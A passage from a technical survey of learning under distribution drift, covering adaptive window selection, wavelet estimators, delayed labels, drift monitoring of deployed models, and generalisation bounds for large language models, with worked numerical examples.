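The best window depends on the drift rate, which a learner rarely knows, and a wrong guess can make the bound much worse. In the running example, the best window of 630 examples gives an excess-risk bound of 0.19 with unit constants. A learner that overestimates the drift rate by a factor of 100 trains on 29 examples, and its bound rises to 0.59. One that underestimates it by the same factor trains on about 13,600 examples, and its bound is vacuous. A correct but loose upper limit on the drift rate also weakens the bound. If the stream does not drift, a learner that allows for a rate of 0.0001 still discards all but the last 630 examples, so its statistical term never falls below 0.13.

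Hanneke and Yang therefore asked whether a learner could find a good window from the data alone. Mazzetto and Upfal showed in 2023 that it can, even with noisy labels. An earlier method covered the realisable case.

### Counting mistakes when labels are clean

In the realisable case, the current target makes no mistakes on recent examples unless the target has changed, and slow drift adds only a few. Hanneke and colleagues turn this into a rule: take the longest window that some predictor in the class still fits with few mistakes. On the last $m$ examples, "few" means fewer than

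$$K\big(d\ln(m/d) + \ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

for a constant $K$. The same predictor must also stay within the limit on every shorter window. Otherwise the learner could accept a predictor that fits the old examples well and fails on the newest ones.

The current target is one of the candidates, so the rule's window is at least as long as the longest window on which the target stays within the limits. On the target's window, both the target and the chosen predictor make few mistakes, so they disagree on few inputs. Uniform convergence then implies that they rarely disagree on new inputs either. Up to a constant factor, the resulting error bound is the same as for a learner that knows every drift rate in advance. The rates may vary in any way, and the target may occasionally change completely.

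With $K = 1$, the target in the running example stays within the limit for about 1,000 examples. But the proof requires a $K$ of at least 145, which makes the limit larger than the window for every window of up to about 10,500 examples. The rule could not then reject such a window even if every predictor were wrong about every example in it.

The rule also fails when labels are noisy, for a different reason. If noise flips 10% of the labels in a stream that never drifts, the best predictor still makes about 100 mistakes per 1,000 examples. With $K = 1$, the window would stop growing at about 400 examples.

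### Doubling the window while error rates agree

Mazzetto and Upfal compare error rates instead of counting mistakes. Their algorithm starts with $r = 1$ and repeats these steps:

1. For each predictor in the class, compare its error rate on the last $r$ examples with its error rate on the last $2r$. Call the largest difference $D(r)$.
2. If $D(r) \le 4S(r,\delta)$, double $r$ and compare again.
3. If $D(r)$ is larger, or if the stream has fewer than $2r$ examples, stop and train on the last $r$.

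The threshold depends on the sampling error. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor's error rate on a fixed window of $r$ examples is within $(C_1 + C_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt r$ of its average risk there. The algorithm then uses

$$S(r,\delta) = \frac{C_1 + C_2\sqrt{2\ln(\pi^2/(6\delta))} + C_2\sqrt{2\ln(\log_2 r + 10)}}{\sqrt r}.$$

The last term in the numerator makes the limit hold for all the windows 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at once. It adds little to the limit, since for $C_2 = 1$ it grows only from 2.1 at $r = 1$ to 2.6 at $r = 1{,}000{,}000$.

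If the class contains the opposite of each of its predictors, the learner can find $D(r)$ with a single training run instead of checking every predictor. The learner reverses the labels of the newer $r$ examples, leaves the older $r$ as they are, and finds the predictor with the lowest error rate on all $2r$. A predictor that does well on this altered set is right about the older examples and wrong about the newer ones, so its error rate on the original labels is much higher for the newer examples. $D(r)$ equals one half minus the lowest error rate on the altered set. Other classes need two such runs.

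### Why the learner need not estimate the drift

A learner cannot measure how far its window is from the current distribution, because it has only one example from that distribution. But to decide whether to double the window, it only needs to know how much the drift error might grow. This growth is at most the discrepancy between the average distributions of the original and doubled windows, which the learner can estimate well because both windows contain at least $r$ examples.

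The proof assumes that all the sampling limits hold and tracks $21S(r,\delta)$ plus the drift error. This sum is an upper bound on the largest gap between error rate and current risk.

- **Doubling never raises the bound.** If $D(r) \le 4S(r,\delta)$, the two average distributions differ by at most $5S(r,\delta) + S(2r,\delta)$, after allowing for sampling error in both windows. The drift error grows by no more than this. Meanwhile the statistical part falls from $21S(r,\delta)$ to $21S(2r,\delta)$, and $S(2r,\delta)$ is only about 71% of $S(r,\delta)$. The fall outweighs the growth, which is why the proof needs a factor as large as 21.
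- **Stopping is justified.** If $D(r) > 4S(r,\delta)$, the two average distributions differ by more than $2S(r,\delta)$. At least one of them is then more than $S(r,\delta)$ away from the current distribution. So some distribution among the last $2r$ is that far away too, and the best guarantee for any window of $2r$ or more examples includes a drift term above $S(r,\delta)$.

The bound at the chosen window is therefore at most 22 times the best value that any fixed window could give. (Mazzetto and Upfal print 21 in the last line of this argument, but their sum is 21 + 1.) For binary classification, the predictor trained on the chosen window has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an excess risk of order

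$$\min_{r\le T}\left[\sqrt{\frac dr} + \max_{t<r}\mathrm{disc}(P_T,P_{T-t}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(\ln(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\right].$$

This is the excess risk under $P_T$, and predicting one step later adds at most $2\Delta$. When the drift rate is constant, the bound has order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, the same as if the learner knew $\Delta$. Without drift, the bound decreases as $\sqrt{d/T}$, apart from the small extra logarithm.

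This is consistent with the earlier example of two streams that no estimator can tell apart, one with a fresh coin toss for every label and one with all the tosses made in advance. The algorithm picks the same window on both. The bound is small and correct on the first stream but usually vacuous on the second, because neighbouring distributions there differ completely about half the time.

Mazzetto and Upfal also extend their lower bound for estimating a distribution to classification, and show that no learner can improve on this order. Let $\Delta_r$ again bound the drift within the last $r$ steps, and let $\Phi$ be the smallest value of $\sqrt{d/r} + \Delta_r$ over all $r$. If $\Phi$ is below 1/3, every algorithm has an expected excess risk of at least $0.022\,\Phi$ on some stream that satisfies these drift bounds. In the running example, this lower bound is about 0.004.

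### What the constants do to the rule

The order of the guarantee is a poor guide to what the algorithm does on a stream of realistic length. Take $C_1 = \sqrt{10}$, $C_2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. (Mazzetto and Upfal in one place print $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ for the order of $C_1$, but their classification theorem uses $\sqrt d$.) The last $2r$ examples include the last $r$, so $D(r)$ is half the difference between the error rates on the newer and older halves and cannot exceed 0.5.

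| Window $r$ | Threshold $4S(r,\delta)$ | Can the rule stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.52 | No, because $D(r)$ is at most 0.5 |
| 8,192 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 16,384 | 0.26 | Yes |

On a long stream the learner therefore trains on at least 8,192 examples, 13 times the best window for a known drift rate. With unit constants, the excess-risk bound at that length is 0.85, compared with 0.19 at the best window. The rule is unlikely to stop even at 8,192. If no risk changes by more than 0.0001 per step, a predictor's average risks over the last 8,192 and the last 16,384 steps differ by at most 0.35, so only sampling fluctuations could push $D(r)$ past the threshold.

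The rule can also miss a complete change. Suppose labels keep one meaning for most of a million steps and then gradually reverse over the last 10,000. At $r = 8{,}192$, the old target's average risks on the two windows differ by 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.37. At every later doubling, the difference roughly halves, while the threshold falls by only about 30%. Ignoring sampling fluctuations, the rule never stops early. The learner trains on the last 524,288 examples and chooses the old target, which was wrong on only 1% of them but is now always wrong. The theorem still holds because its bound exceeds 1 for every window on this stream.

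Without drift, the proof's bound on the excess risk falls below 1 only when the window reaches 131,072 examples. The i.i.d. bound, with all its constants, is about 0.75 at 1,000 examples.

The rule's scaling is much better than its constants. If the learner replaced $4S(r,\delta)$ with $\sqrt{d/r}$, then under steady drift at the full rate, again ignoring sampling fluctuations, it would stop at 2,048 examples, where the unit-constant bound is 0.27, but the theorem would no longer apply. The algorithm is also limited to an $S$ given by a formula that holds for every distribution. The learner cannot substitute a Rademacher complexity estimated from its own data, because the proof requires a known rate at which the limit falls when the window doubles.

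### Comparing trained predictors

Because $D(r)$ is a maximum over the whole class, changes that do not affect the choice of predictor can still stop the algorithm. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare only the predictors that the learner would use. Let $\hat h_k$ be the predictor trained on the last $k$ examples. A window $k$ is *admissible* if, for every shorter window $i$, the average loss of $\hat h_k$ on the last $i$ examples exceeds that of $\hat h_i$ by at most a threshold $\tau(i)$. The learner picks the longest admissible window.

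In the earlier example, where label noise rises from 5% to 15%, the discrepancy is 0.10. With enough data, Mazzetto and Upfal's rule would detect a difference and stop enlarging the window. Under Huang and Wang's rule, the learner can keep the old data because the correct classifier performs best on both the long and short windows. Their general theory also treats the two distributions as close, since it requires only that each predictor's excess risks under them agree up to a constant factor and a small added amount. Here the excess risks are $0.9V$ and $0.7V$, where $V$ is the share of inputs on which a predictor disagrees with the correct classifier, so they differ by a factor of 9/7 and the added amount is zero.

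Huang and Wang set $\tau(i)$ to the same order as the sampling error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that error is $\sqrt{d/i}$ in general and $d/i$ for losses whose risk curves upwards around a single minimum. To save computation, the learner can try only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and permanently discard data older than the window it last chose.

Their guarantee covers the total excess risk over $N$ steps. They divide the stream into the smallest number $J$ of segments within which the changes are no larger than the sampling error. With one example per step, and again ignoring logarithms, the total is of order $Jd$ for curved losses and $J + \sqrt{JNd}$ otherwise. Counting segments can give a much smaller bound than adding up all the movement. Suppose a mean alternates between two values 0.001 apart for a million steps. The total movement is 1,000, which gives a bound of order 10,000.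 But the whole stream is a single segment, so the bound based on segments is of order 1.

Huang and Wang apply their method to scheduling nurses from weekly counts of emergency visits in New York City. Scheduling with data more than six months old cost twice as much as scheduling with only the previous week's data. Their method cut costs by 3% to 64%, depending on the benchmark. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses the same selection rule to forecast financial risk. The constants are still a difficulty, since Huang and Wang's general theorem requires thresholds of at least six times the sampling error.

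### Correcting an average at several scales

In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) use no window. They first estimate the current mean of a noisy series. Their simplest estimator uses *Haar wavelets*, which describe a series through differences between averages of neighbouring blocks. It starts from the average of the whole history, then adds the difference between the newest half's average and that overall average, the difference between the newest quarter's average and the newest half's, and so on down to the latest observation. Before adding the differences, it sets to zero each one that noise could explain and shrinks the others towards zero. Without this step, the estimate would equal the latest observation.

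Each of these differences compares the last $r$ observations with the last $2r$, as Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does. That algorithm stops at the first large difference, whereas the wavelet estimator keeps the large differences at every scale. Other wavelets can follow smooth trends, which a plain average over a window cannot do well.

For classification, Baby and colleagues apply the estimator to each predictor's sequence of losses and choose the predictor with the lowest estimated current risk. This takes one minimisation, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm needs about 20 for a million examples. But the estimator shrinks each predictor's losses separately, so the quantity to minimise is no longer a simple count of errors, and existing training software may not apply. The excess-risk bound also grows by a factor of order $\ln n$ for $n$ examples. Including constants, the factor multiplying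 $\sqrt{d/n}$ exceeds 400 at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, so for $d = 10$ the bound is vacuous even without drift.

In their simulations, Baby and colleagues estimated two signals at 500 time points from noisy observations. One signal jumped at random between 0 and 1, and the other was a wave with a changing frequency. The table gives the mean squared errors when the methods were not given the noise level. The second method, from Han, Huang and Wang's *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024), chooses a window for estimating a model's current error. Aligator is an older forecasting method that combines many simple predictors.

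| Method | Jumps, low noise | Jumps, high noise | Wave, low noise | Wave, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazzetto and Upfal | 0.210 | 0.219 | 0.512 | 0.514 |
| Han and colleagues | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.384 | 0.407 |
| Aligator | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.234 | 0.235 |
| Haar wavelets | 0.243 | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| Smoother wavelets | 0.188 | 0.307 | 0.020 | 0.129 |

The wavelet methods were far better on the wave, but the two window methods were better on the jumps when the noise was high. Baby and colleagues ran the window methods with the constants from the theorems. The error of Mazzetto and Upfal's method on the wave hardly depends on the noise, as one would expect if the method almost never shortened its window. The comparison therefore tests those constants as much as the window approach.

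The results on real data were closer. The task was to choose among models of apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months. When only 1% of the data was available for validation, the Haar wavelet method had an error of 0.072, compared with 0.079 for Han and colleagues' method. With 5%, Han and colleagues' method had the lower error, 0.072 compared with 0.074.

### When recent labels are incomplete

All these methods assume labels are final. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) studies outcomes that take years to arrive, such as loan defaults. A loan counts as a negative until it defaults. Suppose 10% of each year's loans eventually default, but only a fifth of those defaults have happened so far among the newest loans, and two fifths among the previous year's. The observed default rates are then 2% and 4%, and a window rule will treat the difference as drift.

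Yin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, rules of this kind keep only the newest group, even though nothing has changed. In the example, the learner would estimate a rate of 2%. More data makes this outcome more certain, and any longer window would have given a smaller error. ADWIN, a widely used drift detector that cuts its window where two parts disagree, fails in the same way.

The remedy is to divide the observed defaults by the number of loans, with each loan weighted by its group's *maturity*, the share of the group's eventual defaults that has already occurred. With 1,000 loans in each of the two groups, this gives $(20+40)/(200+400)$, or 10%. A window rule based on this estimate again comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error. But it needs accurate maturities, and an error in the newest group's maturity causes an error that more data cannot remove. In tests,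 correcting labels in this way reduced the error in classifiers' predicted rates by 73% for small-business loans and 91% for US federal civil cases.

### The window dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* objects more broadly that whether a detector finds drift depends on which windows it compares. In its example, the mean of a series rises from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. A detector that splits the series in the middle compares two averages about 5 apart, although the means at the two ends are 10 apart. A split near one end represents that end accurately but the other poorly. The learner would already have to know the drift to choose the right split.

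The second part of the objection is that it is usually impossible to check whether an alarm was correct, because real streams do not come with a record of when their distributions changed. Higher accuracy after an alarm does not confirm it either, because the alarm triggers retraining on newer data, and frequent retraining often helps whether or not the distribution has changed.

The experiments covered 11 data streams and four drift detectors, including ADWIN. A random forest trained only on the first 100 examples did badly on several streams, with an accuracy of 14% on one where a regularly retrained forest reached 81%. When all the forests updated equally often, a forest retrained from scratch on a fixed schedule beat both online forests on all 11 streams. Forgetting old data was often unnecessary, since the best version of the retrained forest used the entire history on eight streams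 and only the latest batch on the other three.

These results are a good reason not to discard old data whenever a detector raises an alarm. They are weaker evidence against the window rules above, which the experiments did not include. Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem bounds the excess risk of the final predictor and does not require the learner to identify when a change occurred. If the examples are independent, the proof also guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that when their rule stops early, some recent distribution differs from the current one. The dilemma does apply when the rule keeps doubling the window, because, as the example of reversing labels shows, agreement between two windows is not evidence that nothing has changed.

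### The cost of computation

Each comparison in Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm requires empirical risk minimisation, which can take exponential time. The algorithm still works if the learner can compute $D(r)$ only to within a factor $\alpha$, but its guarantee worsens by a factor of order $\alpha^2$. Even a good approximation can be hard to compute.

Efficient methods exist for drifting linear classifiers under stronger assumptions. The table omits constants and logarithms and sets $d = 10$, $\Delta = 0.0001$ and, where it applies, a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$ between every input and the boundary. In the last row, $\eta$ is an upper limit on the probability that noise flips a label.

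| Method | Labels | Inputs | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmbold and Long | clean | any | $d\sqrt\Delta$ | 0.10 |
| Crammer and colleagues | clean | uniform on a sphere | $(d\Delta)^{1/4}$ | 0.18 |
| Hanneke and colleagues | clean | uniform on a sphere | $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ | 0.03 |
| Ma and colleagues | clean | margin $\gamma$ | $\sqrt\Delta/\gamma^{3/2}$ | 0.32 |
| Ma and colleagues | noisy | margin $\gamma$ | $\eta + \Delta^{1/3}/\gamma$ | $\eta$ + 0.46 |

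Helmbold and Long's method relies on short windows of about $1/\sqrt\Delta = 100$ examples. A single linear classifier has a fair chance of fitting every label in such a window, and linear programming can find it quickly. Crammer and colleagues instead analyse a variant of the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts a linear classifier after its mistakes. The margin-based errors do not depend on the number of features, so they are most useful when there are many. With 1,000 features, Helmbold and Long's bound would be vacuous, but the values in the last two rows would stay the same.

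The algorithm for noisy labels, published by Ma and colleagues in June 2026, works in blocks. In the first half of each block, it adjusts a linear classifier after every example, like a perceptron but with weights that allow for noise. It then tests all the resulting classifiers on the second half and uses the best one throughout the next block. The noise, called *Massart noise*, may differ from input to input.

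The guarantee bounds the learner's risk relative to $\eta$, not relative to the best predictor's risk. If noise flips 20% of labels at a few inputs and almost none elsewhere, the best predictor may have a risk of 0.02, but the guaranteed bound is still above 0.2. Even without drift, no efficient algorithm is expected to do substantially better in general. If the noise rate is the same at every input, Ma and colleagues can run the algorithm with several values of $\eta$ and bound the excess risk over the best predictor.

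The logarithms matter here too, because for $\Delta = 0.0001$ the prescribed block is 8,550 examples long, and a predictor's risk can change by 0.86 over that many steps. The algorithm also takes the drift rate, the noise limit and the margin as inputs, so it does not solve the problem of unknown drift. Ma and colleagues point out that the recent methods that adapt to an unknown drift rate all rely on empirical risk minimisation, so they are not efficient in general.

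## Judging what a computed bound says about a learner in use

Most figures so far for the running example use constants of 1, which is enough to compare windows or classes but not to guarantee anything about a particular learner. With the actual constants restored, the bound allows a higher error rate than tossing a coin would give. Testing the finished model gives a much better figure, but for a narrower question.

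### The running example with its constants

If Massart's and Sauer's lemmas limit the complexity term, the excess-risk bound for a window of $m$ examples is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(em/d)}{m}} + (m+1)\Delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The table gives its value for $d = 10$, $\Delta = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Window $m$ | Complexity | Drift | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
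| 630 | 0.808 | 0.063 | 0.108 | 0.979 |
| 2,250 | 0.478 | 0.225 | 0.057 | 0.760 |
| 5,000 | 0.340 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0.878 |

The best window is now about 2,250 examples and the bound is 0.76, four times the 0.19 obtained with unit constants. The complexity term makes up 63% of the bound. At $m = 630$ this term is 6.4 times $\sqrt{d/m}$. The 6.4 is the product of a factor of 2 from bounding both the chosen predictor and the best one, a factor of 1.41 from Massart's lemma, and a factor of 2.27 from the logarithm.

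A bound of 0.76 is not strictly vacuous, because it is below 1, but it is weaker than the guarantee for a coin toss. A coin toss has a risk of 0.5 on any stream, so its excess risk is at most 0.5 without any data. The sharper form of the proof, which does not double the complexity term, gives 0.50 at a window of about 1,500 examples, which only matches the coin toss.

The learner may still do better than a coin toss. On the earlier stream with ten inputs, any learner has an expected excess risk of at least about 0.035, so the worst case lies between 0.035 and 0.50, and the theory does not determine where. Chaining would remove the logarithm, but Mohri and Muñoz Medina do not specify the constant in their VC bound, so their corollary cannot be used to compute a number.

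The explicit bound still scales in roughly the same way as the simple formula with unit constants. Dividing the drift rate by eight halves the error in the simple formula and lowers the explicit bound from 0.76 to 0.40, a factor of 0.53. Doubling $d$ multiplies the simple formula's error by 1.26 and the explicit bound by 1.20. At the best window, the explicit bound's complexity and confidence terms together are 2.4 times its drift term, close to the factor of 2 in the simple formula.

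The number itself changes when the explicit constants replace unit constants, and so does anything calculated from it. For an excess risk of 0.1, the allowed drift rate is 0.000015 with unit constants but about a hundredth of that with the explicit ones, because the rate depends on the cube of the error.

Loose constants can also lead to a bad choice of window, because they inflate the complexity term and make old examples look more useful than they are. Suppose the statistical error is close to $\sqrt{d/m}$. A learner that follows the explicit bound trains on 2,250 examples, where the unit-constant sum is 0.29, instead of on 630, where it is 0.19.

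### Testing one frozen model

Now suppose that someone freezes a trained model $h$ and tests it on the $m$ most recent examples, none of which played any part in training. As with any held-back sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the complexity of the class drops out. If the examples are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{T+1}(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{(m+1)\Delta}{2}.$$

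In the running example, the margin is smallest at about 530 test examples, where it is $0.053 + 0.027 = 0.08$, including all constants. A model that errs on 10% of those examples has a next-step risk below 18%, with 95% confidence. The drift rate here only has to limit how much this one model's risk changes, which may be much less than the largest change in the class.

The test does not show how close the model is to the best predictor in the class. If the model errs on 40% of the test examples, the best predictor might err on 2% or on 40%. But excess risk is never greater than risk, so the test does limit it. For the model with a 10% error rate, the excess risk is also below 0.18, a far better guarantee than 0.76. The bound for the whole class is available before anyone has trained a model, so people can use it to choose the class and window.

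Testing several frozen models and keeping the one with the lowest error increases the margin only slightly. For $k$ models, the union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(k/\delta)$, which raises the best margin to 0.10 for ten models and 0.12 for a thousand.

The larger drawback is that the test uses up the newest data. Reserving the last 530 examples pushes the training window 530 steps into the past, which can add 0.11 to the drift term of the excess-risk bound. Retraining on everything after the test avoids this, but the retrained model has not itself been tested. Alternatively, the learner can reserve every second example. This splits the newest examples between training and testing, but the 530 test examples then span 1,060 steps, which doubles the drift part of the test margin to 0.053.

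The choice of 530 examples also relies on a known drift rate. Han and colleagues choose the test window from the data. For each candidate window, their method does the following:

1. It averages the model's losses and computes a sampling margin from their observed variance.
2. It compares this average with the average over every shorter window. Any difference that the two sampling margins cannot explain counts as evidence of drift.
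3. It adds the largest such difference to the sampling margin, and then picks the window with the smallest total.

Under a constant drift rate, the resulting error is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, or 0.05 with unit constants, and the method can be run without knowing $\Delta$. The theorem's own constants are again much less favourable. For a model with an error rate near 10% and a history of 10,000 examples, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only about 0.55.

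In their experiments, Han and colleagues dropped the part of the margin that does not depend on the variance, and they tested model selection rather than the assessment of a single model. When estimating the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, their method had an excess error of 0.0024, compared with 0.0017 for the best fixed window (64 weeks) and 0.0067 for the worst (one week). For apartment prices in Dubai, their method had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window (four months) and 0.095 for the worst (the longest). A fixed window of 16 periods had the same errors as their method in both cases, but an owner would have had to know in advance to choose that length.

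### Repeated checks

An owner who tests a model once will probably test it again. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated forever, even if the model is stable.

A simple remedy is to divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the checks, for example by giving check $k$ a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of it, since these fractions add up to 1. In the running example, this raises the margin at the hundredth check on 530 examples from 0.08 to 0.14.

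A *confidence sequence* is usually better for checking after every example. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define it in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid at all times simultaneously, so an owner can look and stop whenever they like.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) build a monitor from such sequences. Before deployment, they compute an upper limit on the model's risk from a labelled sample. They then update a lower limit on its average risk since deployment as each new label arrives. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the examples are independent and the loss is bounded, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most $\delta$, however the distribution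 drifts.

However, the average risk since deployment is slow to reflect a change. Suppose a model's risk is 0.05 for 100,000 steps and then jumps to 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average takes another 12,500 predictions to reach the threshold, even if the monitor could observe the true risks. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every step, which can find late changes sooner. The usual measure of false alarms for such a procedure is the average time until the first one.

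All these methods need labels, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many domains the labels for recent predictions are late or incomplete. If labels arrive 1,000 steps late in the running example, every test example is 1,000 steps older, and the margin can rise from 0.08 to 0.18. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer true labels. A second model labels most of the inputs, and a few true labels in each round correct its average error. The estimated risk is unbiased no matter how poor the second model is. But the method still needs some true labels in every round, and it tracks the same slow average.

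Dependence between forecast errors can invalidate a monitor's false-alarm guarantee. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead. Their monitor places notional bets against the assumption that the forecast errors are equally likely in any order, and it raises an alarm when the winnings reach 20 times the stake. If the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. But consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly dependent. In a simulation, adding only this overlap raised the number of runs with false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for a scoring rule that did not learn.

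In the same experiments, a frozen model's errors showed a lasting change more clearly than the errors of a model that updates itself, which is a reason to keep a frozen model running beside an updating one. The updating model adapted to the change within one forecast horizon, and its errors then no longer showed it, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. With feedback that would be available in practice, the updating model was also less accurate than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

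### Why VC bounds fail for large networks

For a linear classifier, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity also scale with the number of parameters in modern language models, which often makes bounds based on them uninformative.

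Suppose a network has 4 billion parameters and $d$ equals that number. The complexity term $\sqrt{2d\ln(em/d)/m}$ falls below 1 only when $m$ exceeds about $5.4d$, which is over 21 billion independent labelled examples. Under drift, the learner cannot wait for that many. Even with constants set to 1, an excess risk of 0.1 would require a drift rate of at most $4\times10^{-14}$ per step.

A uniform convergence bound covers every predictor in the class. A network with far more parameters than examples can often fit arbitrary labels, so the bound has to allow for weights that memorise the sample, even if training found a much simpler predictor.

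### Counting bits instead of parameters

A *compression bound* takes account of the predictor that training actually found. Before seeing any data, one gives each predictor $h$ a share $P(h)$ of the failure probability, with the shares adding up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

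Equal shares give the earlier bound for a finite class. Another option is to fix a file format in advance and assign a share of about $2^{-C}$ to each predictor that takes $C$ bits to store. The complexity is then about $C\ln 2$, plus a small term for encoding the file's length. A huge network can have a tight bound if its file has few bits compared with the number of examples.

If the classifier in the running example stores each of its ten weights in 8 bits, there are at most $2^{80}$ different classifiers. The finite-class formula reduces the sharper excess-risk bound from 0.50 to 0.31, at a window of about 1,050 examples. The stream and the drift rate are unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from counting the class differently. The bound now compares the learner with the best classifier with 8-bit weights, which may be slightly worse than the best one overall.

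*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this idea to a learner that picks its predictor at random from a distribution $\rho$, which may depend on the data. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, give a standard example for losses between 0 and 1. For a prior distribution $\nu$ and a number $\lambda > 0$, both fixed in advance,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)\big] \le \frac{\lambda}{8m} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

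The *KL divergence* measures how far $\rho$ has moved from the prior. If $\rho$ puts all its weight on a single predictor $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the best $\lambda$ gives the compression bound. Chugg and colleagues make many such bounds valid at all sample sizes at once and extend them to dependent data. For dependent data, they bound the average of the past risks, each conditional on the history before it. A bound on this average does not bound the next risk without a further assumption.

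### What the bounds for language models cover

A language model assigns probabilities to the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its loss, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A bound on this loss is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability.

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models treated whole documents as independent examples, and they worked only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead treated each token as an example. Tokens are far more numerous than documents, but they depend on one another. To handle this dependence, they used a martingale argument like the one Kuznetsov and Mohri use for time series, which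 relies on the fact that the difference between each token's loss and its expected value given the preceding text averages zero.

This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. At 2 bits per weight, its 70 billion weights take about 140 billion bits. The training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the bound, which multiplies the range of the loss, is about 0.2. At 16 bits per weight it would be 0.57. *Quantisation*, the rounding of weights to a few bits, is therefore essential to the result. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that such a bound holds for the rounded model but not necessarily for the original.

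The martingale argument handles dependence between tokens but not later changes in the text. Lotfi and colleagues bound the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training data. The bound would apply if someone kept those contexts and drew a new next token for each. It does not apply to new contexts from the same source, let alone from a source that has since changed. Kuznetsov and Mohri account for such changes with their conditional discrepancy, which has no counterpart in the language-model bound.

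Lotfi and colleagues argue that their quantity is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation to it was 97.9% correlated with average accuracy on other tasks. This suggests that the quantity ranks models well, but it doesn't guarantee their performance on those tasks.

Later bounds are tighter or apply to other kinds of training. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap for models whose parameters and training tokens grow in proportion. The bound depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights. As models grow, the first stays constant and the other two fall, so the bound on the gap shrinks. None of the three measures a change in distribution.

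Non-vacuous bounds can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, and uniform guessing would give 15.62. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from uniform guessing.

Zhu and colleagues obtained much tighter results in July 2026 by bounding the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then transferred what it had learned to a small set of adjustments to the original model, with 16 numbers at each of 249 places and five possible values for each number. The complexity term counts only these adjustments, which take up roughly 9,000 bits, because the original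 model was fixed in advance. With 456,285 mathematics questions, those bits lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 0.08. Across four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51%.

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Zhu and colleagues state that it fails under a change of domain unless labelled data from the new domain are available. If such data are available and the model was fixed before anyone looked at them, the compression term disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains. For 1,000 new questions with 64 answers each, the margin is about 0.05. This is the frozen-model test again. It would work equally well for a model that can't be compressed, and it covers only the distribution the new questions came from.

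### Switching between known regimes

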